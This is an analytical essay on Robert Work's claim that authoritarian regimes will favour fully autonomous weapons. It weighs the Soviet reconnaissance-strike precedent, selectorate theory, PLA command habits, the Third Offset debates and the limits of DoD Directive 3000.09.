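# Robert Work's claim that authoritarian regimes will favor fully autonomous military systems

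## What Robert Work said, and the Soviet precedent he cited

Robert O. Work was US Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, from 2014 to 2017. He was mainly responsible for the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's effort to regain a military lead over China and Russia, chiefly through artificial intelligence and autonomy. In 2015 and 2016 he argued that authoritarian governments, which do not trust their own people, would tend toward fully automated weapons, while the United States would pair humans with machines and leave the main decisions to the humans. Either prediction could be wrong even if the other is right.

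Here, an "offset" is a way of making up for an enemy's larger numbers. Work described the history of American offsets at a public event in Washington on 5 December 2016, transcribed in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016). In the 1950s, military planners told President Eisenhower that deterring the Soviet Union in Europe with conventional forces would take 92 NATO divisions. Eisenhower balked at the cost and relied on battlefield nuclear weapons instead. The nuclear threat lost credibility once the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity in the 1970s, so the Pentagon turned to precision-guided weapons and what Work called battle networks, which combine sensors to find targets, a command system to decide what to do about them, and weapons to strike them. By Work's account, Russia and China had since roughly caught up. The Defense Science Board,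 a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, told him that the most important next step was to put AI and autonomy into the American networks.

DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reports that in May 2016 Work summed up the strategy as a bet that these technologies would bring "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". In collaboration, a machine helps someone decide, as the F-35's helmet does when it presents a mass of sensor data to the pilot. In combat teaming, people and unmanned systems operate together, as the Army's Apache helicopters do with Gray Eagle drones. Human-machine teaming is a convenient name for both.

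People can keep different degrees of control over a weapon. With a human in the loop, a person approves each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine engages by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The Defense Department's 2012 policy, Directive 3000.09, defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Work thought in terms of delegation, the handing of a decision to a subordinate or a machine. He said repeatedly that the United States would delegate to machines only where human reactions are too slow, as in cyber defense, electronic warfare and missile defense. The Navy's Aegis air-defense system, for example, has had an automatic mode since 1986. In his account, a person would make every offensive decision to kill.

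The difference between the American approach and the authoritarian one depends partly on what counts as a person making the decision. At Brookings, Work recalled an American air group commander off Saipan in the Second World War who told his pilots to attack a carrier if they found one, otherwise a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, and so on down a list. An autonomous weapon would get the same kind of list and attack something on it. Work counted this as human control because a person had set the priorities. But a weapon that finds several ships and picks one has selected its target, so it could well count as fully autonomous under the directive's definition.

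### The speech of December 2015

Work made the claim on 14 December 2015 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank he had once led. He had spent most of the speech on technology and was answering the complaint that the Third Offset was only about technology. He then offered "a hypothesis" about authoritarian regimes "who believe people are weaknesses in the machine". He said such regimes see people as "the weak link in the cog", who cannot be trusted, and "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" (Work, 2015, transcript, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*).

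Work said he knew this because the Soviets had conceived of their reconnaissance-strike complex in exactly this way. The phrase is a Soviet term for sensors, command systems and precision weapons linked into a single network. "It was going to be completely automated," he said.

Work presented the idea first as a hypothesis and then, within two sentences, as something he knew, based on one historical case. His wording also leaves unclear whether the claim covers all authoritarian regimes, on the assumption that they all distrust their people, or only those that do. The narrower claim is easier to defend but predicts less, because someone would first have to show that a given government, such as China's, distrusts its soldiers.

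Work added that if the competition instead pushed an authoritarian regime to give its people more initiative, its armed forces would become more meritocratic and more democratic in approach, which would also help the United States in the long run. He had made a similar point five weeks earlier, on the evening of 7 November (Pellerin, 2015), at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. According to the Department of Defense transcript, *Reagan Defense Forum*, he said that an authoritarian power forced to copy American concepts would see changes in its military and ultimately in its society, and that these would make war less likely. This position suits a strategist, because the rival loses either its edge or its hostility. It also makes the prediction awkward to test, because if China began to trust its junior officers with more decisions, the hypothesis would look wrong but the strategy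 would look vindicated.

### A second reason for automation

Work had made part of this argument before the December speech. *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College* quotes him telling a conference at the Army War College that authoritarian forces would "never, ever be able to match the creativity" of American volunteers. The Washington Times (2015) dates the remark to 8 April 2015. In December, he added to this claim about the quality of people by describing what a government does about people it considers a liability.

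Work reportedly gave a different motive at a Washington Post event on 30 March 2016. According to the newspaper's report, which the Daily Herald ran as *The killer robot threat*, he said that authoritarian regimes might find independently acting weapons more attractive because such weapons would consolidate the ability to take action among a handful of leaders. This is the reporter's paraphrase, which quotes only the words "authoritarian regimes". The Pentagon's account, *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War* (Pellerin, 2016), omits the remark but records that Work defined autonomy as handing authority over to an unmanned system.

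Work's December and March reasons are different. In December, he argued that people are unreliable because they may disobey, improvise, panic or change sides, and a machine will not. That would give a government with loyal, well-drilled troops little reason to automate. In March, his reason was that automation keeps power at the top. This can appeal to leaders even when every soldier is dependable, since each officer with authority to act shares in power the leaders would like to keep for themselves.

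Work came close to the March version in his own words in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), which the Pentagon's journal *Joint Force Quarterly* published on 26 January 2017. He said an authoritarian regime might view humans with decision authority as a possible "impediment to the achievement of the master plan", and might take them out of the loop "in favor of algorithms that the regime leadership prefers". His answer includes both motives, removing people who get in the way and replacing them with algorithms the leadership chooses.

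At a Brookings event in December 2016, Work returned to the theme of unreliability, saying that authoritarian regimes view their people as "potential sand in the gears", while Americans view theirs as potential sparks of innovation. He contrasted Soviet automation with American battle networks in which pilots coming off a mission used chat rooms to tell the next crews what had worked. He did not make the claim every time he explained the strategy. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a long account he gave to a European audience in Brussels in April 2016, he promised that humans would always decide on lethal force but did not mention what authoritarian governments would prefer.

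Work softened his prediction over these thirteen months. In December 2015 he said that authoritarian regimes "will naturally gravitate" to total automation. A year later he said only that they "may gravitate towards more delegation to machines", and in the interview that they "might" take a different approach. "More delegation" is also a much weaker forecast than "totally automated", and much more likely to come true, since almost any modernizing military will delegate more to machines than it used to. Work remained as firm as ever about the Soviet precedent. At Brookings he described the Soviet complex as "totally automatic", and in the interview he said "we know" that the Soviet Union thought this way.

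### The Gerasimov quotation

At CNAS, Work also cited Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff. According to Work, Gerasimov "recently said" that the Russian military was preparing to fight on a roboticized battlefield and might soon create a fully roboticized unit "capable of independently conducting military operations". Work asked his audience to remember the quotation, then stated his hypothesis.

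The remark was almost three years old. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, traced it to an article that Gerasimov published in 2013, and included the sentence before it, in which he says that there are flying drones today and that walking, crawling and jumping robots will fill the battlefields of tomorrow. The article was based on a speech he gave that February to Russia's Academy of Military Science, which the chief of the General Staff addresses every year. The Jamestown Foundation's *Gerasimov Appeals for Military Science to Forge New Forms of Combat* describes the speech as an appeal to military scientists to help the General Staff develop foresight about future war. Western commentators later read a "Gerasimov doctrine" into it. In that setting, the line about robot units was a prompt for researchers rather than the announcement of a program, though it shows that the head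 of the Russian military thought such units possible and worth studying.

Work's translation, "independently conducting", suggests machines that decide for themselves. A version on the quotation site Quotewise has "fully robotic formations capable of conducting independent combat operations". Soldiers commonly call an operation independent when a unit fights it without being part of a larger formation, and a robot unit could do that with people directing it remotely. Neither version gives distrust of Russian soldiers as a reason for building robotic formations.

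### The reconnaissance-strike complex

The NATO nuclear launchers and armored units that Soviet planners most wanted to hit in the late 1970s and 1980s kept moving. *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice* (Vego, 1990), a study for the US Army based on unclassified Soviet, East German and Western publications, describes the older procedure. Troops reconnoitered a target before commanders planned the action and again just before the strike, and a tank unit could drive away in between. A reconnaissance-strike complex would remove the need for the final look by linking sensors, command post and weapons so closely that detection and strike were nearly simultaneous. The cycle from identification to destruction was to last no more than 6 to 10 minutes, and under favorable conditions artillery fire could arrive two minutes after recognition.

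Work's phrase "completely automated" has a basis in this literature. Soviet authors defined the complex as a "unified automated system", and they thought that new small computers made it possible to integrate reconnaissance, control and strike into "a fully automated system". But in Vego's account, the Soviets defined an automated weapons control system as "a man-machine system" for gathering and processing the information needed to control weapons well. Each complex had a command post, and reconnaissance data served as a basis for decisions. Designers were to fit the flow of information to the "physiological capabilities" of the crew. This describes people working at consoles under great time pressure, which does not fit Work's claim in the 2017 interview that the Soviets would press the "I believe button" and let the machine make the decisions. At Brookings a few weeks earlier, he had used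 the same phrase for what American sailors do when sixty missiles are coming at an Aegis ship.

The motive in these histories is speed. Adamsky's (2010) chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* explains the reasoning that targets were becoming more mobile and better at deception, which would shorten the time between finding and losing them, so sensors and precision weapons had to be linked through command channels. That reasoning doesn't include distrust of soldiers. Work's other motive, power at the top, has a little more support. Adamsky notes that Soviet theorists expected the new technology to allow more control from the center, and Vego calls Soviet command highly centralized and reportedly very rigid.

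But distrust and the wish for control could also work against automation. A few specialists dominated the large Soviet computer centers, and the authorities strictly limited data transfer and the number of users. Vego expected resistance to making the automated control systems smaller and more widely distributed, because this would give their users more independence.

Distrust may still have played a role. Soviet officers writing in professional journals were unlikely to say that they wanted automation because conscripts were unreliable, and they avoided discussing their own systems directly. The open literature establishes that speed was a sufficient reason for automation, but it cannot settle whether distrust was an unstated reason as well.

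A more damaging problem for Work's use of the precedent is that Soviet journals discussing reconnaissance-strike complexes were usually describing American weapons. According to Vego, Soviet writers' prime examples included Assault Breaker, a US program for striking tank formations far behind the front, and the JSTARS surveillance aircraft. Adamsky reports that a Soviet military dictionary labeled the complex a "foreign term". The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) explains the Soviet expression by referring to guided submunitions, an airborne American radar called Pave Mover, and automated command and control. The foreword to Andrew Krepinevich's 1992 Pentagon assessment of the subject, which CSBA also published, credits the United States with laying the groundwork for the revolution and Soviet theorists with thinking about where it led.

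American analysts treated the concept as a Soviet innovation, and as a theory it largely was. But the Soviet design that Work presented as the authoritarian opposite of the American way of war was based in good part on how the Soviets interpreted what the Americans were building. Work's own usage also suggests this. Earlier in the CNAS speech, he said that "reconnaissance strike complexes" was the Soviet name for American precision weapons, and at the Reagan forum he called the human-machine network he wanted for the United States "the reconnaissance strike complex of the 21st Century".

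The Soviets never fully built the complex. The army practiced the concept in large exercises in 1983 and 1984, but Adamsky judges that the state lacked the political, economic and cultural capacity to put it into effect. The hardware was also poor. According to Vego, Soviet manufacturers guaranteed their minicomputers for only 200 hours of error-free work, when the world standard was 20,000 to 40,000. This does not contradict Work, who said only that the Soviets "conceived" the complex as automated, but it means there is no working Soviet example to show how much commanders would have left to the machine.

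The Soviet Union did field one system designed to kill almost automatically, called Perimeter, but Work did not cite it in making his case. Perimeter became operational in the mid-1980s and was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if a first strike destroyed the leadership in Moscow. The best-known account, *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the journalist David Hoffman, says that Soviet designers considered a version that would launch without human action, but the leadership shied away from it. The system they built kept a small crew of officers in a hardened bunker. If the leadership had activated the system in a crisis, contact with the leadership was then lost, and sensors registered nuclear explosions, the crew was to fire command rockets that would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

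On that account, the Soviet state kept officers in the chain for the decision where it had most reason to fear that an officer would be disloyal or hesitate. It also passed the power to launch down to them instead of keeping it among a handful of leaders. However, public knowledge of Perimeter comes largely from retired Soviet officers and engineers, and it remains uncertain how much freedom the crew would have had to refuse.

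## Does distrust of people lead to automated weapons?

The reconnaissance-strike complex and Perimeter don't show that authoritarian governments in general would rather rely on machines than on soldiers. That claim needs an argument about what such governments want, and Work gave only a sentence or two of one. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, reached a similar view. In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), he warned that discussion of military robots had focused on the United States and might be missing trends elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he wrote that autocracies "do not trust their people in the first place", so they find it "inherently attractive" to hand some military decisions to algorithms and rely less on humans to fight.

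Horowitz's claim is more modest than Work's. "Some elements of military decision-making" could mean software that plans supply convoys, which a government could use widely without fielding any fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz also doesn't explain why distrustful rulers would turn to machines rather than their usual remedies, such as political officers in every unit, rival security services and generals chosen from the ruler's family. The fullest explanation comes from an argument about repression at home.

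### Paying the people with guns

Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons, made that argument in March 2016 on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She began from selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed to explain how leaders stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In a democracy, the coalition is so large that a leader can reward it only with things everyone shares, such as roads and schools. A dictator may need only a few hundred generals and officials, and it is cheaper to pay them privately. The dictator has to pay them because they could otherwise defect to a rival.

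Roff argued that a ruler who can automate repression escapes part of this bargain. Every dictatorship so far has depended on people to do its watching and killing, and people are "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle". A ruler wouldn't have to pay autonomous weapons, which Roff imagined connected to systems that recognize faces and follow people's movements and online activity. A ruler who had them could intimidate the members of the coalition instead of buying their support.

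Roff gave no numbers, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the theory. Suppose 10,000 party members have some say in who rules, and the leader needs the support of 500 of them. A member who deserts to a challenger has about a 5% chance of a place in the new coalition, since the challenger also needs only 500. If machines let any leader do without 300 police and army commanders, the coalition shrinks to 200 and the deserter's chance falls to 2%. The leader then has fewer supporters to reward, and those who remain have more to lose by deserting.

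Roff answered two objections. The first is that rulers need large bureaucracies, and bureaucrats want something in return. She accepted this but replied that nobody has yet seen a system of repression that could do without human enforcers. The second is that people eventually rise up against constant terror. She thought some regimes with good technology and either natural resources or foreign aid to live on might survive anyway, and that others would copy them.

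The machines still need people to program, repair and update them, which is a harder problem for Roff's argument. Those people can switch the weapons off or turn them on the ruler, so they join the winning coalition, and they are harder to replace than police officers. The coalition may still shrink, but its remaining members would be powerful. Roff was also writing about control at home, while Work was predicting how authoritarian states would fight other states. A ruler could automate the riot police for her reasons without automating the tank brigades.

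*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations of why rulers gave ordinary people the vote. One is that rulers needed mass armies, and soldiers were easier to raise in exchange for political rights. This would help explain why most European countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of major wars. A ruler who fights with machines doesn't need to make that exchange. Von Knebel adds that democracies have had more motivated soldiers, an advantage that disappears if soldiers stop mattering. The paper also lists a lower risk of coups among the ways AI could entrench autocrats.

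If von Knebel is right, autocrats would gain more from military automation than democratic leaders would, but this gives them a motive only if they expect that advantage. The paper is a literature review about the future of democracy and doesn't test whether any autocrat has bought weapons for these reasons.

Another argument for the link is that some states have plenty of money but few capable soldiers. Horowitz notes that countries with high labor costs or small populations favor technologies that replace labor with capital. His examples are mostly democracies, such as Australia and Canada, but the reasoning applies at least as well to an oil monarchy with a badly trained army. A good drone pilot takes years to train, but a state that has bought a good targeting algorithm can copy it onto every new drone. If the drones are also cheap, the state can make up for its army's lack of skill by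 buying many of them.

Distrust could still be an indirect cause, because a ruler who promotes officers for loyalty will get worse officers and then need machines to make up for them. But a rich autocracy with a small, perfectly loyal population would have the same reason to automate. If states like these filled their armies with autonomous weapons, Work's prediction would come true without his explanation being right.

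### Leaders who do not delegate

In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese-language military sources, Kania (2017) found reasons why distrust could either encourage or discourage automation in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. The PLA keeps authority at high levels and is reluctant to let junior officers decide much. Better communications have made this worse by enabling "skip-echelon command", in which commanders bypass the levels below them to direct small units, or even particular weapons, themselves. Kania thought this practice could reflect distrust, and that AI might appeal to the PLA as a way to avoid relying on unreliable subordinates.

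She also thought the same habits could make Chinese leaders reluctant to "delegate" to AI, because they would risk losing control. This was one reason she thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon, although she expected it to have fewer objections than the US military to taking humans out of the loop.

The disagreement between Work and Kania depends on what an authoritarian leader distrusts. A leader who distrusts people because of their families, grievances and ambitions can solve the problem by using machines. But a leader who distrusts any decision made out of their sight has as much reason to distrust an autonomous weapon as a human subordinate. Kania gives a small example of software causing the kind of trouble that Work associated with people. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots, one of them made by Microsoft, after comments that criticized the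 Party as "corrupt and incompetent". Chatbots aren't weapons, but the episode would give a party official little confidence that machines will reliably do what they are told to do.

Horowitz distinguishes automated systems, which follow steps their designers programmed in advance, from autonomous ones, which have some latitude in how they pursue a goal. A leader who fears independent decisions should prefer automated systems, so Work's phrase "totally automated" may describe authoritarian preferences better than "fully autonomous" would. But automated systems are rigid, so they cope badly with an enemy who does something unexpected.

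Distrust could also lead a military to use a lot of AI without any autonomous weapons. Kania expected the PLA's preference for central control and its belief in scientific command to make leaders rely more on AI for their own decisions. A general with software that summarizes reports from the whole front can personally give more orders and leave even fewer decisions to the captains.

### A drone unit cut off from headquarters

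A ruler who fears disloyal officers at the front doesn't need autonomous weapons to deal with that problem while the radio link to the drones works. Operators can control the drones from the capital with a security officer standing behind them. A reader commenting on Roff's Duck of Minerva post suggested a similar arrangement for riot-control robots. A few armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators, whose every action would be digitally recorded. The operators would also have less reason to desert because they would be out of danger.

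If the enemy jams the link, the ruler's standing orders could let the captain take over, let the drones choose their own targets, or ground everything until the link returns.

If the drones choose their own targets, the captain can't spare a town where he has relatives, agree to a private truce with the opposing unit, or send the drones toward the presidential palace. The drones follow a list of priorities from headquarters, much like the one the air group commander gave his pilots off Saipan, and they keep fighting even if the captain has fled. A ruler worried about coups also avoids having a young officer become famous for winning a battle alone.

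But the ruler loses the ability to change the plan. If the government agrees to a ceasefire an hour after the link fails, the captain might hear about it on the radio and stop. The drones would carry on unless their designers had planned for this. They might attack the ruler's own retreating troops, or start an unwanted war by attacking a neutral ship. The ruler also has to trust whoever wrote the software and loaded the list, and hope the enemy can't fool the sensors.

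Units that share software are also more likely to fail all at once than units with human captains. If a ruler has a hundred such units, each with a captain who has a 2% chance of changing sides, the ruler loses two units on average. If one program with a 2% chance of containing a fatal flaw or an enemy's back door replaces all the captains, the average loss is still two units, but the ruler usually loses none and occasionally loses all hundred at once. Most governments could survive the defection of two captains. The captains' decisions wouldn't be fully independent, because mutinies spread, but officers have to persuade each other to join.

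Automated weapons could also make a ruler more vulnerable to a coup. Soldiers who might refuse the ruler's order to fire on a crowd might also refuse a rebel general's order to fire on the palace guard. If drones obey whoever has the codes, a general who obtained the codes could turn the drones against the ruler.

The jamming forces a choice between letting the captain decide, relying on the drones, and doing nothing, and it would force the same choice on a democracy. A ruler who distrusts the captain is left with the last two options, and to that extent Work was right that distrust favors machines over officers. But distrust doesn't make using the drones more attractive than doing nothing, and a ruler who fears a coup more than a lost battle could well ground them.

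A ruler may not have to choose between remote control and autonomy when buying drones. Horowitz points out that a remotely piloted MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, would look the same from outside as an autonomous version, because the difference is software. A distrustful government could install the autonomous mode, keep it switched off and turn it on only when it was losing. One Chinese article that Kania cites suggests using AI to help small, scattered units with both their missions and their ideological work. AI would then be used to keep a unit's captain loyal instead of replacing the captain.

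### Why democracies would automate too

Horowitz thought that nearly all kinds of government have reasons to develop military AI. Democracies want to put fewer soldiers at risk and reduce the burden of war on the population, and he expected AI to help with this even more than remotely piloted aircraft do, because it needs fewer people. Many rich democracies also struggle to find recruits. He cited Mick Ryan, an Australian general who argued that AI and robotics could help countries make up for a small population. A democratic government might choose autonomy for the cut-off drone unit simply to avoid putting a captain and a dozen crew so close to the front.

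Work's claim is hard to test because an autocracy may build autonomous weapons to act faster, save lives or resist jamming, as a democracy would. Evidence for the claim would have to show that distrustful governments automate more than trusting governments that have similar technology and face similar enemies.

Even then distrust might not be the reason. Kania suggested that the PLA might face fewer or different legal and ethical constraints than the US military, and von Knebel expects autocracies to be less reluctant to use lethal autonomous weapons. Having fewer constraints is a simpler explanation than Work's, and it would apply even to an autocracy whose soldiers were completely loyal. We would expect a government with few scruples to use the weapons wherever they help it win, but a government motivated by distrust to use them first where loyalty is weakest, for example in internal security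 forces or in units of conscripts from a rebellious province.

### Automation needs people and institutions

A regime may also want to replace people without being able to. Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI has succeeded in business because companies have plenty of data, many chances to train their systems and laws that everyone more or less follows. War is rare and unpredictable, and no such laws govern it. Armies that adopt AI are therefore likely to need more institutionalized procedures to make it work.

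Lindsay argues that a new technology replaces some things and makes others more valuable. The car replaced the horse-drawn carriage, but it needed roads, repair shops and gasoline stations. In the same way, a ruler who replaces gunners with algorithms will need more people who can collect good data, check that the systems work and decide what they should do. Similarly, Horowitz says militaries will need trained people to test the reliability of AI and may have to change whom they promote, and Kania says automated systems may often require more skilled personnel. A government that automates because it distrusts its people could end up depending on a smaller and better educated group of them.

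Some authoritarian states may be able to automate their armies. Lindsay associates AI innovation with the liberal order, but the conditions he describes are reliable data and settled procedures, and an authoritarian state with a professional civil service and large technology companies can have both. Personal dictatorships would find it harder. Subordinates who fear the leader hide bad news, which makes the data for the algorithms unreliable, and a leader who keeps institutions weak so that rivals cannot use them also weakens what automated systems depend on. These rulers have the most reason to distrust their soldiers, so if this inference from Lindsay's argument is right, the authoritarian governments that most want to automate will often be the least able to do it well.

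Von Knebel would partly disagree. Soviet central planners couldn't process all the information they collected, and AI might remove that weakness, since machine learning benefits from having all the data in one place. But the reports collected could still be false. A weak state could also buy its weapons abroad, as Roff expected some to do. That might be enough for a simple loitering drone, but automating a whole network of sensors and weapons would take much more than a purchase.

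### Authoritarian armies that trusted their officers

This argument assumes that authoritarian governments distrust their soldiers, but some haven't. Work compared the competition over AI to the period between the world wars, when the Germans developed blitzkrieg from technologies available to everyone. Sydney Freedberg, who reported Work's December 2015 speech for Breaking Defense, noticed that Germany was an awkward example for Work's argument. In the First World War, the German army developed infiltration tactics, in which small teams of stormtroopers used their own initiative to slip through gaps in the British and French lines. Nazi Germany added tanks, radios and air support to these tactics and outmaneuvered the slower commanders of two democracies.

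Nazi Germany is a clearer example than Imperial Germany, which had an elected parliament. The Nazi government crushed dissent at home but still encouraged its officers to think for themselves in battle. Work's reasoning doesn't apply to a government that trusts its officers in this way, so his claim can hold only for authoritarian regimes that distrust theirs.

Work conceded part of this, telling the same audience that he was "not willing to say" that the American advantage in people would last. He believed the United States had "a marked advantage as we start", but said that if its rivals began to empower their junior leaders and let them make mistakes, and did it better than the Americans, "that's a problem". So he didn't think distrust was a fixed feature of authoritarian armies, and he saw automation as a tendency that a government could resist.

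His other remark, that rivals who gave their people more initiative would become more democratic, could make the hypothesis impossible to refute. An authoritarian government that automates confirms the hypothesis. If it trusts its soldiers instead, it becomes more democratic by his account, and Work's defenders can say it no longer counts as authoritarian.

Classifying governments by how their leaders gain and lose power, before looking at how their armies fight, avoids this problem. The remark then becomes a separate prediction that a government will become more democratic if it lets its soldiers use their initiative. The German example counts against that prediction, since Hitler's tank commanders used their initiative and his government didn't become more democratic. China would count against the main claim if it gave junior officers real authority for ten years, kept people in charge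 of lethal decisions and remained a one-party state.

Work also left out the possibility that a government will trust neither its officers nor its machines. Such a government could keep every important decision with a few people at the top, control its drones from the capital and ground them when the link fails. Kania's description of skip-echelon command makes this realistic for the PLA. This outcome would count against Work's hypothesis, and his remark about democracy couldn't account for it, because the lower ranks would have gained no initiative.

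## How the claim was used in US policy

Work made his claim while trying to win support for the Third Offset Strategy. He had promised that people would decide when to use lethal force, and a skeptic could reply that this would make American weapons slower than an enemy's. Work could answer that if authoritarian regimes automated because they distrusted their people, their choice came from a political weakness and was not evidence about which weapons fight better. On this reasoning, the United States could keep people in control because it thought that was right, and expect that to help it win. At CNAS, Work said that "tech-savvy people who've grown up in a democracy" would beat people who had grown up with the same technology under an authoritarian regime.

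Work also used rival automation as a reason to invest. He told the same audience that China was putting a lot of money into robotics and autonomy, and he quoted the Defense Science Board's view that the United States was in this competition "whether we like it or not". This fits awkwardly with his argument that total automation is a mistake distrustful governments make, because a rival that makes this mistake should be less of a threat. Work could answer that even badly used automation would beat an American military that had none. That answer is consistent, but it requires machines that are good enough to justify the spending and still not good enough to operate without people in charge.

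Ash Carter, the Defense Secretary and Work's superior, gave a simpler reason for keeping people involved when the military uses force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Need for a Human in the Loop* quotes him as saying, "I'm certain our public will insist on a human being involved." His reason doesn't depend on a prediction about rivals, and it would hold even if human control led to lost battles.

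### The budget

Work told the CNAS audience to expect roughly $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test whether he had picked the right technologies. The planned sum was apparently much smaller. *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Dixon, Ebner et al., 2016), a study by a seminar at the Pentagon's Eisenhower School, cites a Defense News report that the Defense Department planned to spend $3.6 billion on Third Offset technologies in fiscal 2017.

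The two figures may differ because Work had several years of spending in mind, though he didn't say so. The Pentagon plans its spending five years ahead, and $3.6 billion a year for five years would be $18 billion, a little above his range.

Dixon and colleagues report another $3 billion for human-machine collaboration and teaming over the multi-year plan, or about $600 million a year if spread over five years. This new money for Work's central idea was small by Pentagon standards. The Defense Department spent more than $6 billion on unmanned aircraft in 2015, including operations and maintenance, though the categories overlap because some of that paid for drones that work alongside crewed aircraft.

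### The chess tournament

Work's evidence that human-machine teams would beat machines alone came from chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2005 an online tournament let entrants use any help, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it against grandmasters who also had computers. Work explained the result as human strategy combined with a computer's tactical sharpness. Kasparov, who later wrote about the tournament, gave more credit to the amateurs' skill in managing their computers. His explanation suits Work's argument even better, because it means a military with well-trained, inventive people could beat one with the same computers.

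But chess programs kept improving. The best are now far stronger than any human, and a person who overrules one will usually make its move worse. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and think for days, the leading players draw nearly all their games. If human judgment still added much, we would expect players with better judgment to win more often. Teams of humans and programs had an advantage for some years and then mostly lost it, which is a poor precedent for a strategy that was supposed to last for decades.

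People could remain useful for much longer in war than in chess. In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practice against itself millions of times. In war, as Lindsay argues, data is scarce. For example, an officer may know that a line of trucks is carrying refugees because a village priest telephoned that morning, and nothing in the targeting system's training would have prepared it for that.

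Some military tasks are more like chess than others. Engineers can simulate the flight of an incoming missile many times, and an interceptor either hits or misses, so we would expect people to become unnecessary in missile defense first. Chess also gives each side its own time to think, so a player can consult a partner without giving the opponent extra moves, but in a gunfight the side that waits for a person to agree may not get to act at all.

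### Exceptions for speed

Work accepted this point for defense. When an attack comes "at machine speeds", he said, "we want to have a machine that can protect us." His example was Iron Dome, the Israeli system that works out where incoming rockets will land and ignores those that will hit empty ground. He thought no human operator could keep up with a determined cyberattack either. In electronic warfare, American jets used to bring unfamiliar signals home for specialists to study, and a countermeasure might follow later. Two programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to let the aircraft's systems work out a response during the mission.

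Stopping a rocket, blocking an intruder and jamming a radar don't normally involve choosing a person to kill, so much of Work's contrast still holds despite these exceptions. A rival that sent machines to find and kill soldiers without human approval would still be doing something he had ruled out for the United States.

Work justified automation on the grounds that people react too slowly, but any military that faces fast weapons can use the same justification, including a Chinese one facing American missiles. Attack can also become too fast for people. Work wanted one mission commander to direct a whole swarm of drones, instead of several operators for each aircraft, and someone directing fifty drones can't look carefully at fifty targets. When he listed the technologies behind the strategy, he included "autonomous weapons", though he had called the same item "semi-autonomous" a few minutes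 earlier. American and authoritarian forces could therefore end up with similar weapons.

### Kendall's objection

Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) reports that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, said at an Army conference in Williamsburg, Virginia, in August 2016 that he thought Work was too optimistic. Kendall had recently seen an Israeli experiment with a tank that detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," he said. He said others would do it, and the United States would be at a fundamental disadvantage if it didn't.

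The tank is a hard case for Work's exceptions. It fires back in self-defense, in a situation where people would react too slowly, but it kills the people it fires at.

Kendall agreed with Work that rivals would probably take people out of the decision. His reason was that they would care less about killing civilians and could therefore decide faster. His reasoning didn't involve distrust of soldiers. He conceded that, for now, people with machines might make better decisions than machines alone, but he didn't know how long that would last. He said the trend was against human beings as computers improved.

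If the person in the tank takes two seconds to confirm a shot and stops one mistaken shot in twenty, the check is almost no disadvantage against an enemy who also waits two seconds. But an enemy who fires immediately may destroy the tank during the delay. Work's case for human-machine teams holds only if the mistakes avoided matter more than the seconds lost, and that will vary between settings such as an empty desert and a crowded street.

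The Army's leaders answered Kendall mostly on moral grounds. Army Undersecretary Patrick Murphy said that American soldiers protect people and that the country would not compromise on this, whatever its competitors did. General Dennis Via pointed to the rules of war. Neither answer addresses Kendall's worry that the more careful side might lose.

General David Perkins, who ran the Army's training and doctrine command, replied that an artillery shell is already autonomous once it has left the tube, since nobody can call it back if a school bus drives in front of it. The Army handles this by having trained people study the area beforehand, estimate where civilians will be and write rules for when to fire. He said it could do the same for weapons with far more autonomy. As Breaking Defense noted, rules of engagement are already much like the if-then instructions in a program. Perkins was defending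 human judgment, but he placed it before launch, so a military could follow his procedure conscientiously and still field fully autonomous weapons.

A Pentagon spokesman later said that Kendall had never suggested changing American policies or values and was only pointing out that care for civilians might put the country at a disadvantage.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Participants in this debate often described American policy as stricter than it was. Kendall told the Army conference that the policy required "meaningful human control" over lethal systems, a phrase commonly used by campaigners against autonomous weapons. Dixon and colleagues wrote that the Pentagon had a policy against fielding fully autonomous offensive systems. They reported that Work defended this policy as a reflection of American society and a statement of the government's confidence in its warfighters, the reverse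 of his claim that authoritarian regimes will favor fully autonomous systems.

Directive 3000.09 contains no such ban. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That could mean approving each shot or deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. Senior officials must review and approve most fully autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some systems, such as supervised ones that defend a ship or base against a sudden attack.

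The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Horowitz, who by then ran the department's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the revision "not a major policy change" and said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

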